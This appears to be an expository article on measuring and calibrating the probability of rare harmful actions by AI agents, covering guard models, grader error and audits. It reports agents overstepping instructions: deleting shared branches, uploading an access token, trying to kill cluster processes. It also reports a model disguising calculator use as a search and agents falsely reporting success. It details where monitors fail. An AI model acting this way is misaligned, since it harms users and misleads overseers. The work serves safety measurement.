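# Calibrating Probabilities of Harmful AI Agent Actions When Harm Is Very Rare

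## What calibration means when harm is very rare

An AI agent is a language model that uses software to act on someone's behalf, for example by running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving money. Almost all of its actions are harmless, but a few cause harm. The AI company Anthropic logs incidents with its own agents, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post about its coding agent, describes some of them. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

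People who deploy agents want to estimate the probability that an action will be harmful, sometimes to stop it before it runs and sometimes to decide whether a model is fit for release. These estimates are worth acting on only if they match how often harm occurs. Statisticians call that match calibration, and for common events they check it by counting outcomes. When harm occurs once in ten thousand actions or less often, there are very few harmful actions to count.

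### Harmful actions, forecasts and calibration

A harmful action is an agent action that meets a definition of harm written down before counting starts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two scales that could be used to write such a definition. On the first, a model graded sessions for severity from 0 to 10, where 0 is a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 is damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. The second recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A developer could call an action harmful if it scores 7 or more for severity and the user did not ask for it.

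The base rate is the share of all actions in real use that are harmful, which is also the probability of harm to assign to an action before knowing anything about it. It depends on what counts as harmful and which actions are included in the total. Claude Code lets file reads and edits inside the project run without a safety check, so the harmful share is presumably higher among the actions that are checked than among all actions.

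A forecast is a stated probability that an action, or an agent in a given situation, will prove harmful. Forecasts are calibrated if, among the actions given probability p, the share that proves harmful is about p. The usual example is rain. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid requires that 30 percent of all the events a forecaster puts at 30 percent occur in the long run. Overall calibration is weaker and requires only that the sum of the forecasts for n actions, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, equal the number of those actions that prove harmful.

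This kind of checking comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950) compared 85 rain forecasts with the actual weather in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Rain followed only half of the forecasts of 80 percent or more, and he concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale. American forecasters had the advantage of frequent rain, and by the 1970s they had become good at calibration, as Murphy and Winkler (1977) reported in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*.

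Suppose an agent takes a million actions and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. A forecaster who answers "1 in 10,000" for every action is perfectly calibrated, because the forecasts add up to 100 harms and 100 harms occur. But these forecasts are useless for choosing which actions to stop. A reviewer with time to inspect 1,000 actions would have to pick them at random, and would find 0.1 harmful actions on average. Dawid makes the same point about a forecaster who always states the long-run frequency of rain, and Brier says that a forecaster with no skill should state that frequency.

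The constant forecast lacks discrimination, the ability to separate harmful actions from harmless ones. A model can also discriminate without being calibrated. Suppose a model gives every harmful action a probability of 0.9 and every harmless one a probability of 0.5. It ranks the actions perfectly, but it predicts about 500,000 harms in a million actions when there are 100. Checking only overall calibration can miss worse errors. If all 100 harms fall in one half of the actions, a forecaster who gives that half a probability of zero and the other half 2 in 10,000 predicts the total exactly but is wrong about both halves.

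The gap between ranking and calibration also appears in real systems. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guard models, which judge content or an agent's action, usually before it takes effect, and give a verdict or a risk score. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were two of the best at telling safe from unsafe, but their confidence scores were less reliable than those of another model built on a different principle.

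### Three quantities called "the probability of harm"

The probability of a harmful action can mean the chance that one proposed action will cause harm, the chance that an agent will do harm if it is run again in the same situation, or the rate of harm across all use of the agent. These numbers can differ by several orders of magnitude for the same agent on the same day.

Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up old branches in a repository, and the agent proposes a command that would delete forty of them. A forecast for that command is the probability that it meets the definition of harm. The command is already written, so the uncertainty lies with whoever judges it, who may not know whether the user meant the shared branches or only local copies. Dawid prefers to treat such a forecast as an estimate of the outcome itself, a 1 or a 0, and argues that it is rarely an estimate of an objective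 probability behind the event. On that view, no one can check a single such forecast, only a large group of them.

Language models pick their words partly at random, so if we ran the agent a thousand times from the moment before it chose its command, most runs might delete local copies, some might stop to ask, and a few might delete the shared branches. The elicitation probability, a term from Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, is the probability that one fixed prompt or situation leads the model to a given behaviour. Here it is the share of runs that would end in harm over unlimited repetition. Unlike the forecast for a finished command, it is a frequency that anyone with enough computing time can measure.

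In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 plainly harmful requests to five safety-trained models. With random sampling switched off, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Errors by the model that graded the answers could account for some of that rise. A grader that mislabels one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself produce an apparent harm for 63% of requests. But the same grader found harmful answers for only 17.9% of requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B, so mislabelling probably does not explain most of the rise.

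The rate over all use is an average of elicitation probabilities across the situations in which people put the agent, each weighted by how often it comes up:

base rate = sum over situations of (share of use × elicitation probability)

Agents with the same base rate of harm can differ in how their risk is distributed. The 100 harms in a million actions could come from a million situations that each carry a risk of 1 in 10,000, or from 1,000 situations with a risk of 1 in 10 and 999,000 with none. A developer who finds the 1,000 risky situations in the second case can remove all the harm, whereas in the first case no situation is riskier than any other. Jones and colleagues report that risk is often concentrated in the queries most likely to elicit harmful behavior, which is closer to the second case.

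We can therefore learn little about the base rate from one alarming transcript. Red-teamers, who search for inputs that make a model fail, can show that a failure is possible but not how often it occurs, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request can change its elicitation probability by orders of magnitude, so even a careful measurement of one prompt does not generalize far.

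*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often misbehaviour occurs across all use, based on ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Its graders labelled 13.7 replies per 100,000 as disallowed violent content and 11.4 as help with non-violent wrongdoing. Both rates are close to 1 in 10,000, but they are for chat replies, and harmful actions by agents may be more or less common.

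The rate of harm per action also differs from the chance of at least one harm, which grows with the number of actions. If each of n actions independently carries a risk p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 63% after 10,000 actions, and at least one harm is nearly certain after 100,000.

### What a flag is worth

A guard model's sensitivity is the share of harmful actions it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags. For example, a guard model might have a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The 1% rate is realistic. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) uses it as the strict operating point because guards in production must avoid blocking ordinary traffic.

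Over the million actions, this guard model flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Since 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, a flagged action is harmful 0.89% of the time, or about once in 112.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the counting, and shows which quantity drives it. Write H for "the action is harmful" and F for "the guard model flags it". Then

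P(H | F) = P(F | H) × P(H) / P(F)

P(not H | F) = P(F | not H) × P(not H) / P(F)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(F), the awkward term, and leaves

P(H | F) / P(not H | F) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(F | H) / P(F | not H)

The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). The odds of harm after a flag equal the odds before the flag times the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. In the example, the odds before the flag are 1 to 9,999 and the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. The odds after the flag are therefore 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111, which is a probability of about 1 in 112.

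The absence of a flag is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.1, which lowers the probability of harm to 1 in 99,000. The guard model therefore supports two calibrated forecasts, 1 in 112 for flagged actions and 1 in 99,000 for the rest. Summed over all actions, these forecasts still add up to 100 harms, but they also separate riskier actions from safer ones. A reviewer who inspects 1,000 flagged actions can expect to find about nine harms, compared with 0.1 among 1,000 actions chosen at random. Even a flagged action is very unlikely to be harmful. If the guard model gives its flags a score of 90%, reading that score as the probability of harm overstates it by a factor of about 100.

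Better sensitivity hardly helps. If a guard model caught every harm at the same false-positive rate, the share of flagged actions that are harmful would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%. With the original sensitivity, cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 8%, and cutting it to 0.01% would raise it to 47%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes the same problem in computer security. Axelsson considered a small network with a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate had to be 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of alarms to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine, and he expected that nobody would bother to respond.

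Claude Code's guard model does better than the one in the example, but most of its flags would still be false alarms if harm were very rare. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% on real traffic and a sensitivity of 83% on real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 208. Anthropic gives no base rate, but if it were 1 in 10,000, about 2% of flags would point to real harm. That can be tolerable because a blocked agent usually looks for a safer route, so a false alarm leads to only one retry.

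If several pieces of evidence are independent given whether the action is harmful, each one multiplies the odds by its own factor. Adding is often easier than multiplying, so it helps to use the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)), called the log-odds. In base 10, the example starts at −4.00, the flag adds 1.95, and the result is −2.05. For small probabilities, the odds nearly equal the probability, so the base-10 log-odds give the probability's order of magnitude. A value of −3 is about 1 in 1,000, and −5 is about 1 in 100,000. Machine-learning software generally uses natural logarithms, which make each figure about 2.3 times larger in magnitude but change nothing else.

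### Why errors are best stated as factors

Probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so they look almost identical on an ordinary chart. Over a million actions, though, the first means about 1,000 harms and the second about 10. Suppose one harm costs $50,000 and a human check costs $5. The check averts an expected loss of $50 at 1 in 1,000 but only 50 cents at 1 in 100,000, so it is worth doing only in the first case. In base-10 log-odds, the two probabilities are about two units apart, the same distance as between 50% and 99%.

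For this reason the natural measure of a mistake is the multiplicative error, the factor by which a forecast rate differs from the realised rate. For a forecast f and a realised rate r, it is the larger of f / r and r / f. Williams and colleagues use it for most of their results because, they argue, large multiplicative misses are what materially change the amount of harm to expect. Two of their forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how much the choice of measure matters. They forecast that the model would fabricate facts in 127 of every 100,000 replies, and it did so in 322. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search, they forecast 1.7 and observed 35.2. The absolute error is nearly six times larger for fabricated facts, but the forecast for calculator hacking was plainly worse, with a multiplicative error of 21 compared with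 2.5.

An error expressed as a factor also needs a direction, because a forecast that is ten times too low gives false comfort, while one that is ten times too high wastes effort. Factors are also less informative for large probabilities, since 50% and 100% differ only by a factor of 2. Jones and colleagues therefore report errors both on a logarithmic scale and as plain differences.

### Few positives, artificial positives, changing conditions

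The arithmetic so far assumed that the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate were known. The false-positive rate is the easiest to estimate because harmless actions are plentiful, and Anthropic used 10,000 real ones. For the sensitivity it had only 52 real harmful cases, since each required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice and label it. A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases is based on about nine misses. The base rate is no easier to estimate. A proper calibration check needs many harmful actions, but at a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a team that labels 10,000 actions expects to find only one and has a 37% chance of finding none.

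Synthetic harmful cases are the obvious remedy, but they differ from real ones. Anthropic also generated 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and the guard model missed 5.7% of them, a third of its miss rate on the real cases. The two sets cover different kinds of harm, so the comparison is loose, but a developer with only the synthetic set would have seen a much lower miss rate. Synthetic cases also distort the base rate. Pooled with the real traffic, the 1,052 harmful cases would make up almost a tenth of the test set, about 950 times their share at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. A probability learned on such a set needs correcting before it is used on real traffic.

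What people ask of a model also changes after the measurement, because of new tools, new applications and seasonal habits. A difference between the cases used to make an estimate and the cases it is applied to is called a distribution shift. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more during a single model's life than between that model and its successor, although changes to the system's instructions over that period make the comparison harder to interpret. A base rate measured in March may be off by a factor of two by June, even if the model has not changed.

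## Defining a harmful action and labelling it reliably

Two teams can read the same logs and report base rates that differ by a factor of a hundred because they counted different things. A team first has to decide what one unit of behaviour is, how severe the damage must be, whether it matters that the user asked for the action, and whether a blocked attempt counts. It then has to label a huge number of actions, nearly all harmless, so even rare labelling mistakes can outnumber the harms.

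### What counts as one harmful action

A tool call is a single use of software, such as one shell command. A turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next, and a task is the whole job. Suppose an agent makes a million tool calls, 100 of them harmful, with 10 calls to a turn and 100 to a task. The base rate then depends on the unit, and also on whether the harms cluster:

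| Unit | Number of units | Rate if the harms fall in 100 different tasks | Rate if they come in bursts of five within a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Turn | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Task | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |

Harmful actions may plausibly come in bursts, since an agent that misreads an instruction may delete five branches with five commands. Any of these rates can be the right one to forecast, but a forecast per tool call will look wrong by a factor of up to 100 if it is checked against a count per task.

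A rate per tool call suits a guard model that approves commands one at a time, while a rate per task suits someone deciding whether to hand over whole jobs. Sometimes the available records limit the choice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) scored 998,481 tool calls individually because the company could not link its customers' requests into sessions. Scoring calls individually hides any harm that builds up over several innocent-looking calls and gives more weight to long jobs such as coding, which contribute more calls. Results counted in different units also should not be combined. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food orders. Its automatic check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch of conversations and none of 23 individual defects in another, and they declined to merge the two results into one figure.

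The severity cut-off can matter more than the unit. *Wink* (2026) found misbehaviour in about 29% of coding-agent runs, under a definition that included failed tool calls and drifting from the instructions. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and even that category included sending an email to a customer. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which a developer pushed back. About 90% of these episodes made extra work for the developer and reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage.

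Whether the user's request should excuse an agent's action depends on the study's purpose. In its August 2026 review of coding sessions, Anthropic used its explicitness scale to exclude damage the user had directly ordered. This suits a study of agents' mistakes, but would remove the relevant cases from a study of misuse. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) also scores authorisation and safety separately, but its rubric still counts a harmful action as unsafe when the user consented to it.

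Anyone defining harm must also decide whether to count failed attempts. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs, and the guard model stopped it. A rate based only on completed damage would omit this incident, and it would fall when the guard model improved even if the agent remained just as dangerous. Counting attempts makes the rate describe the agent, but someone then has to judge what a command would have done when nobody saw the outcome. An attempt also differs from exposure to an attack. Wang and Gao revised the labels of two benchmarks so that an agent that met a malicious instruction and resisted it no longer counted as unsafe.

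These choices complete the earlier definition based on Anthropic's two scales. A harmful action is a tool call that the agent issued, whether or not it ran, and that scores 7 or more for severity and 3 or less for explicitness. The explicitness cut-off of 3 is invented. Anthropic's post gives no examples for the explicitness scale, so a team that borrows it would need to write its own.

Anthropic counted sessions containing a harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for. These made up 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those that a guard model supervised. Neither figure is a base rate, because Anthropic drew both groups from sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged.

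Severity is also hard to label consistently. When two researchers independently labelled 100 of Tang and colleagues' episodes, they agreed on the severity of the damage 71% of the time. The model grader matched their final labels 64% of the time, its worst result on any of the six labels. Some labellers will therefore count cases near the cut-off that others leave out. It helps to write down examples on both sides of the cut-off and to report the count at several cut-offs. Anthropic reported several in its comparison, and the gap between the two groups held at every severity level.

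### Why false flags outnumber real harms

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the guard model's rate in the earlier example. Among a million actions with 100 harms, it flags 90 harmful actions and 1,000 harmless ones. About 92% of its flags are false, and the flagged rate, 0.109%, is 11 times the true rate. A guard model's false alarms mostly lead to retries, but a grader's are counted as harm in the estimated rate.

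Missed harms do less damage to the estimate. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest uses language models to estimate what share of views go to forbidden content. For a true rate π, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the relative error of the raw count is

f / π − (1 − s + f)

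A grader with a sensitivity of 50% would lower the count by about half, but the overestimate from false positives has no upper limit. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, false positives outnumber harmful actions by about 10 to 1, an overestimate of about 1,000%. For this reason, Pinterest tunes its grading prompts mainly to reduce false positives.

Published tests of model graders on agent behaviour suggest that a false-positive rate of 0.1% is optimistic. Wang and Gao ran five graders on 5,219 agent runs from four benchmarks. On the largest benchmark, the language model GLM-5.2 caught 31% of the harmful runs and wrongly flagged about 2% of the harmless ones, a rate calculated from its reported precision, recall and accuracy. JEV, a model that returns fixed-form answers instead of text, caught 69% of the harmful runs but wrongly flagged about 17% of the harmless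 ones. More than a fifth of the runs there were harmful. If only 1 in 10,000 were, GLM-5.2 would produce over 600 false flags for every correct one at the same error rates.

Other audits have had similar results. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared an older grader, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with a human annotator on 855 pairs of agent responses. The grader caught 95% to 100% of the unsafe cases, depending on the label, but also flagged 4.5% to 16.5% of the safe ones. Newer models do not clearly solve the problem. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 disagreed with manual safety labels on 31 of 300 interactions, a rate about a thousand times the base rate considered here. Figures like this one also combine missed harms with false alarms, which have very different effects on the count of harmful actions.

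Graders do particularly badly when an agent wrongly reports success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five graders, under several prompts, on whether an agent had finished the job. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, even when given the full task specification. The graders tended to treat a long series of actions as evidence that the work was done.

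A grader's sensitivity is informative only alongside its false-positive rate. Mohammadi (2026) shows this in *trajectory-judge* by inserting faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A grader that saw only the request and the final reply appeared to catch 34% to 76% of four kinds of fault. But those faults left the reply unchanged, so the grader was flagging the faultless originals just as often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs, though 100 runs are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of up to 3.6%.

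### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the grader's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Let q be the share of actions that the grader flags. It consists of the harmful actions caught and the harmless ones wrongly flagged:

q = sπ + f(1 − π) = f + (s − f)π

Subtracting f and dividing by s − f gives

π = (q − f) / (s − f)

or, in words, true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate). Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. In the example, (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) gives 0.0001, the correct answer.

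The correction works well when harm is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used it to estimate how many "skills", add-on packages for agents, have security flaws. Its grader had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%, and the correction moved the estimate only from 26.1% to 26.5%. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the same grader would flag about 580 times as many skills as actually had flaws, and the corrected figure would depend almost entirely on its eight false positives among 137 harmless skills.

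Labelling error can also change a comparison. Anthropic does not give error rates for the model that scored its sessions. If that model had a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% in both groups, the corrected shares would be about 4.9% and 0.5%, instead of 6.3% and 2.4%. The ratio between manual approval and the guard model would then be about 11 instead of less than 3.

When harm is very rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors because it subtracts the false-positive rate from a flagged rate that is nearly the same. Suppose a team measured a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the rate on real traffic is 0.11%, which is one extra mistake per 10,000 actions. The flagged rate rises to 0.119%, and the corrected rate is 2.1 in 10,000, about double the true rate. If the false-positive rate on real traffic is 0.09% instead, the corrected rate is slightly below zero.

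Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the corrected rate, based on the approximate variance

[Var(q) + π² Var(s) + (1 − π)² Var(f)] / (s − f)²

where each variance is that of an estimate. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, uncertainty about the sensitivity almost vanishes, because π² is 1 in 100 million, while uncertainty about the false-positive rate counts nearly in full. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. That is useful for a model's accuracy on a benchmark, but it is a thousand times the rate of harm at issue here.

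A team would have to check about two million harmless actions by hand to bring the standard error down to a quarter of the true rate in the running example. It could get the same precision without the grader by labelling 160,000 random actions, which would contain about 16 harms. The correction saves labelling only if the team can reuse its measured error rates many times.

Lee and colleagues show that a grader's error rates can be safely reused if its mistakes depend only on whether a case is truly positive. This condition often fails for agents. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three graders that judged whether web agents had succeeded. Their sensitivity was 84% to 88% on the shortest third of runs and 18% to 48% on the longest third. The paper also derives the error in the estimate that results from applying one agent's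 error rates to another. When harm is rare, this error is roughly the change in the false-positive rate divided by s − f, which is why one extra mistake per 10,000 actions doubled the estimate.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that in one case, using shared error rates for two models made the better one look worse with high confidence. He recommends checking that s − f is large and similar for both models. This check is sensible, but it isn't enough when harm is rare. The grader in the running example has an s − f of 0.899, well above the 0.09 to 0.67 in Fiedler's main case study, and its corrected rate is still unreliable.

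If the grader flags nothing, there is nothing to correct, as Zhang and colleagues found with their ordering agent. The model that reviewed the agent's conversations recorded many of the problems. Its notes on 220 conversations described 114 faults in order confirmation or the shopping cart, but its form had no category for them, and it filed 113 under "brand voice". The automatic check didn't use the form and responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests.

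A team that only wants to track changes over time can keep the grader fixed, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI, but its rates will then measure how often the grader flags actions.

### Checking flags by hand and auditing the rest

Human labels are more useful when reviewers label the flagged cases. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for rare mentions of pregnancy, takes a similar approach. About 1 report in 1,000 mentioned pregnancy, so a corrected count for all reports would have been meaningless. The study therefore applied the correction only to reports that a first filter had selected, where such mentions were about a thousand times more common.

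In the running example, reviewers would check all 1,090 flags, confirm 90 harms and discard 1,000 false alarms. The grader's false positives now cost labour but no longer distort the count. The ten harms that the grader missed are still hidden among 998,910 unflagged actions. To estimate their number, the team draws 5,000 of these actions at random and labels them by hand. Each had about a 1 in 200 chance of selection, so each harm found stands for about 200:

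estimated harms = harms confirmed among the flags + sum over harms found in the audit of 1 / (chance of selection)

Inverse-probability weighting is right on average because an action with a 1 in 200 chance of selection appears in one audit out of 200 and then counts 200 times. It requires no assumption about the grader, only that the team set the selection chances itself and recorded them.

Any single audit can still be far off. If the grader misses ten harms, there is a 95% chance that the audit finds none of them, which gives an estimate of 90 when the true total is 100. Otherwise the audit usually finds one, which adds about 200 and brings the estimate to 290. Finding none is also weak evidence that the grader misses few harms. Zero harms among 5,000 audited actions is compatible, at 95% confidence, with almost 600 missed harms in the million, so the grader's sensitivity could be as low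 as 13%.

An audit is more precise if it samples suspicious actions at a higher rate. Suppose 10,000 of the unflagged actions scored just below the grader's threshold and contain eight of the ten missed harms. Ameur and colleagues make each action's chance of selection proportional to the standard deviation of its label, with a minimum chance for every action. Here their rule assigns about 840 of the 5,000 labels to the borderline group and the rest elsewhere. A harm found in the borderline group then adds 12 to the estimated total, one found elsewhere adds about 240, and the standard error falls from 45 to 24. In practice the team has to guess where the missed harms are, or learn it from a pilot audit, but a wrong guess makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

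Sampling should favour cases with high risk scores only moderately. At Pinterest, favouring such content raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In Dobi and colleagues' simulations, favouring it much more strongly raised that share to a fifth but made the confidence interval nearly three times wider, because a few cases with very large weights dominated the result.

Random audits also work when the grader's errors differ between agents. In a partly simulated test with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that the Rogan-Gladen correction was wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Estimates that combined the grader's verdicts with a random human audit had a bias below 0.3 points. The test measured success rates far above 1 in 10,000, so it supports the method but does not show how many labels would be needed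 to estimate the rate of rare harm.

All of this assumes that the human labels are correct. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators judged 160 agent runs as safe or unsafe and agreed on only 80% of them. Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three reviewers had a false-positive rate 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's in one policy area and 1.3 points lower in another. Human mistakes matter especially in the audit, where wrongly calling just one of the 5,000 actions harmful adds 200 false harms to the estimate, twice the real total. Every harm found in the audit therefore needs several independent reviewers before it is counted.

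## Getting a small probability out of a guard model

If a guard model answers only "harmful" or "harmless", a developer can assign only two probabilities, one for each answer, such as the 1 in 112 and 1 in 99,000 in the earlier example. To distinguish between actions more finely, the developer needs a score that varies from action to action and can go low enough to express a risk of 1 in 10,000. The developer then has to convert that score into a probability, because few guard models produce scores that match how often harm actually occurs.

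### Four ways to get a score

Most guard models are language models that give their verdict as a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before choosing a word, a language model computes a number, called a logit, for every option. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, turned the logits z of the two answer words into a probability:

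p = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

The log-odds of p are z(unsafe) − z(safe), so a risk of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a gap of 9.2 between the logits, which a model can produce. Storing the log-odds is safer than storing the probability of "safe", because bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, rounds probabilities above about 0.998 to 1. A bigger obstacle is that some interfaces return no token probabilities. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists OpenAI's and Claude's among them.

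A developer can also train a guard model to output a single number. ResponseGuard, presented in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, compares its internal summary of a conversation with a few learned patterns for safe and harmful content, and converts the difference into log-odds. The log-odds always lie between −10 and 10, so the lowest possible probability is about 1 in 22,000. The model can therefore output a risk of 1 in 10,000, but not one of 1 in 100,000.

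The easiest method is to ask a model to state a probability, but the answers are very coarse. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) asked two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, how likely it was that an email was phishing. Claude used only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10. The smallest value above zero was 5% for Claude and 10% for GPT-4o, so an email with a true risk of 1 in 10,000 would get either zero or a number at least 500 times too high. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) looked at the token probabilities of two open-weight models as they stated their confidence, and found that 92% and 94%, respectively, of the probability on the leading candidates fell on multiples of five.

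If token probabilities are available, averaging over the digits a model might have written gives a finer score. This gave Merdjanovska and colleagues at least 630 distinct values per dataset, compared with at most 12 from the stated numbers, but it hardly changed the average calibration error. Near zero, such a score mostly reflects the small chance that the model would have written "5" instead of "0", and it is unclear why that chance should track a risk of 1 in 10,000.

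The last option is to run the guard model many times and take the share of runs that end in "harmful". Twenty runs can give 0 or 5% but nothing in between, and if the rate is 1 in 10,000, it takes 10,000 runs to expect one "harmful" verdict. The share also measures how consistent the guard model is, not how accurate. A model that misreads a harmless command the same way every time will return "harmful" in 20 runs out of 20. In the ResponseGuard study, rerunning a reasoning guard changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text, so most shares would be close to 0 or 1.

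Running the model several times is more useful when it states a probability each time. Bista and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three GPT-4o runs and got 105 distinct scores instead of 33. At a false-positive rate of about 0.5%, sensitivity rose from 28.5% to 73.2%. Averaging three runs improves the ranking, but it can only lower the smallest possible nonzero score to a third of its single-run value.

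### Scores stuck at 0 or 1

A token probability can take any value from 0 to 1, but it is often close to 0 or 1, especially if the model reasons before it answers. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3-8B to detect unsafe text and measured its probability of "unsafe" with and without written reasoning. Reasoning made the model more accurate overall, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught only 13.8% of the unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it. If 1 in 10,000 texts were unsafe, a flagged text would have a 1 in 726 chance of being unsafe with reasoning and a 1 in 251 chance without it.

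Chegini and colleagues traced the loss to models becoming more confident in wrong answers. In one example, the probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as a model wrote out its reasoning. Wrong verdicts then get the same near-certain scores as correct ones, so no threshold can separate them.

The ResponseGuard study found an even more extreme case. A reasoning guard with 3 billion parameters gave scores of 0 or 1 99.8% of the time, and it kept only about a tenth of its sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 1%. Such a guard effectively gives a yes/no flag, which doesn't show which flagged actions are the riskiest.

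Turning reasoning off sometimes makes detection worse. On a set of questions about COVID-19, where the task was to spot answers that the source text did not support, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of them with reasoning and 26.6% without, again at a false-positive rate of 1%. Averaging the two scores raised this to 79.2%. Asking the model to state its confidence works less well than using token probabilities. On the safety datasets, stated confidence caught 10.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning, compared with 30.6% for token probabilities. With reasoning, the figures were 15.5% and 16.8%. On several datasets, stated confidence caught no unsafe texts.

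### What calibration tests of guard models have found

Most studies report the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets in 2024 and found average errors of 11 to 29 percentage points, mostly because the models were overconfident. The errors also depended on which model wrote the text. For replies to attempts to bypass safety training, WildGuard's error was 9 points when the replies came from Qwen and 37 when they came from Koala.

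Some newer guard models do better. The one in *Safety Reconstructed* had an average error of 8.75 points. ResponseGuard's was 4.3 points, and rescaling its scores with a single number, called a temperature, reduced that error to 1.5 points.

Liu and colleagues also ran a small test that is more relevant to rare harm, in which they gave the guard models a blank input. A calibrated guard model should return a probability no higher than about the base rate. Llama-Guard gave a 24.5% probability that the blank was unsafe. WildGuard gave 0.5%, which is 50 times a base rate of 1 in 10,000. When the input was the single word "unsafe", Llama-Guard's probability rose to 82%, so a harmless command that contains an alarming word might also get a high score.

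In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model on estimated risks instead of yes/no labels. They stopped a language model a few tokens into its reply, generated 16 continuations and used the share judged unsafe as the training target. This share estimates the elicitation probability from that point on. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, ProbGuard's calibration error averaged 3.7 points, compared with 13.1 for the best of 13 other methods and about 20 for stated confidence. The test favoured ProbGuard because the test targets were built in the same way as its training targets, and because many of the other methods were designed to judge the text already written.

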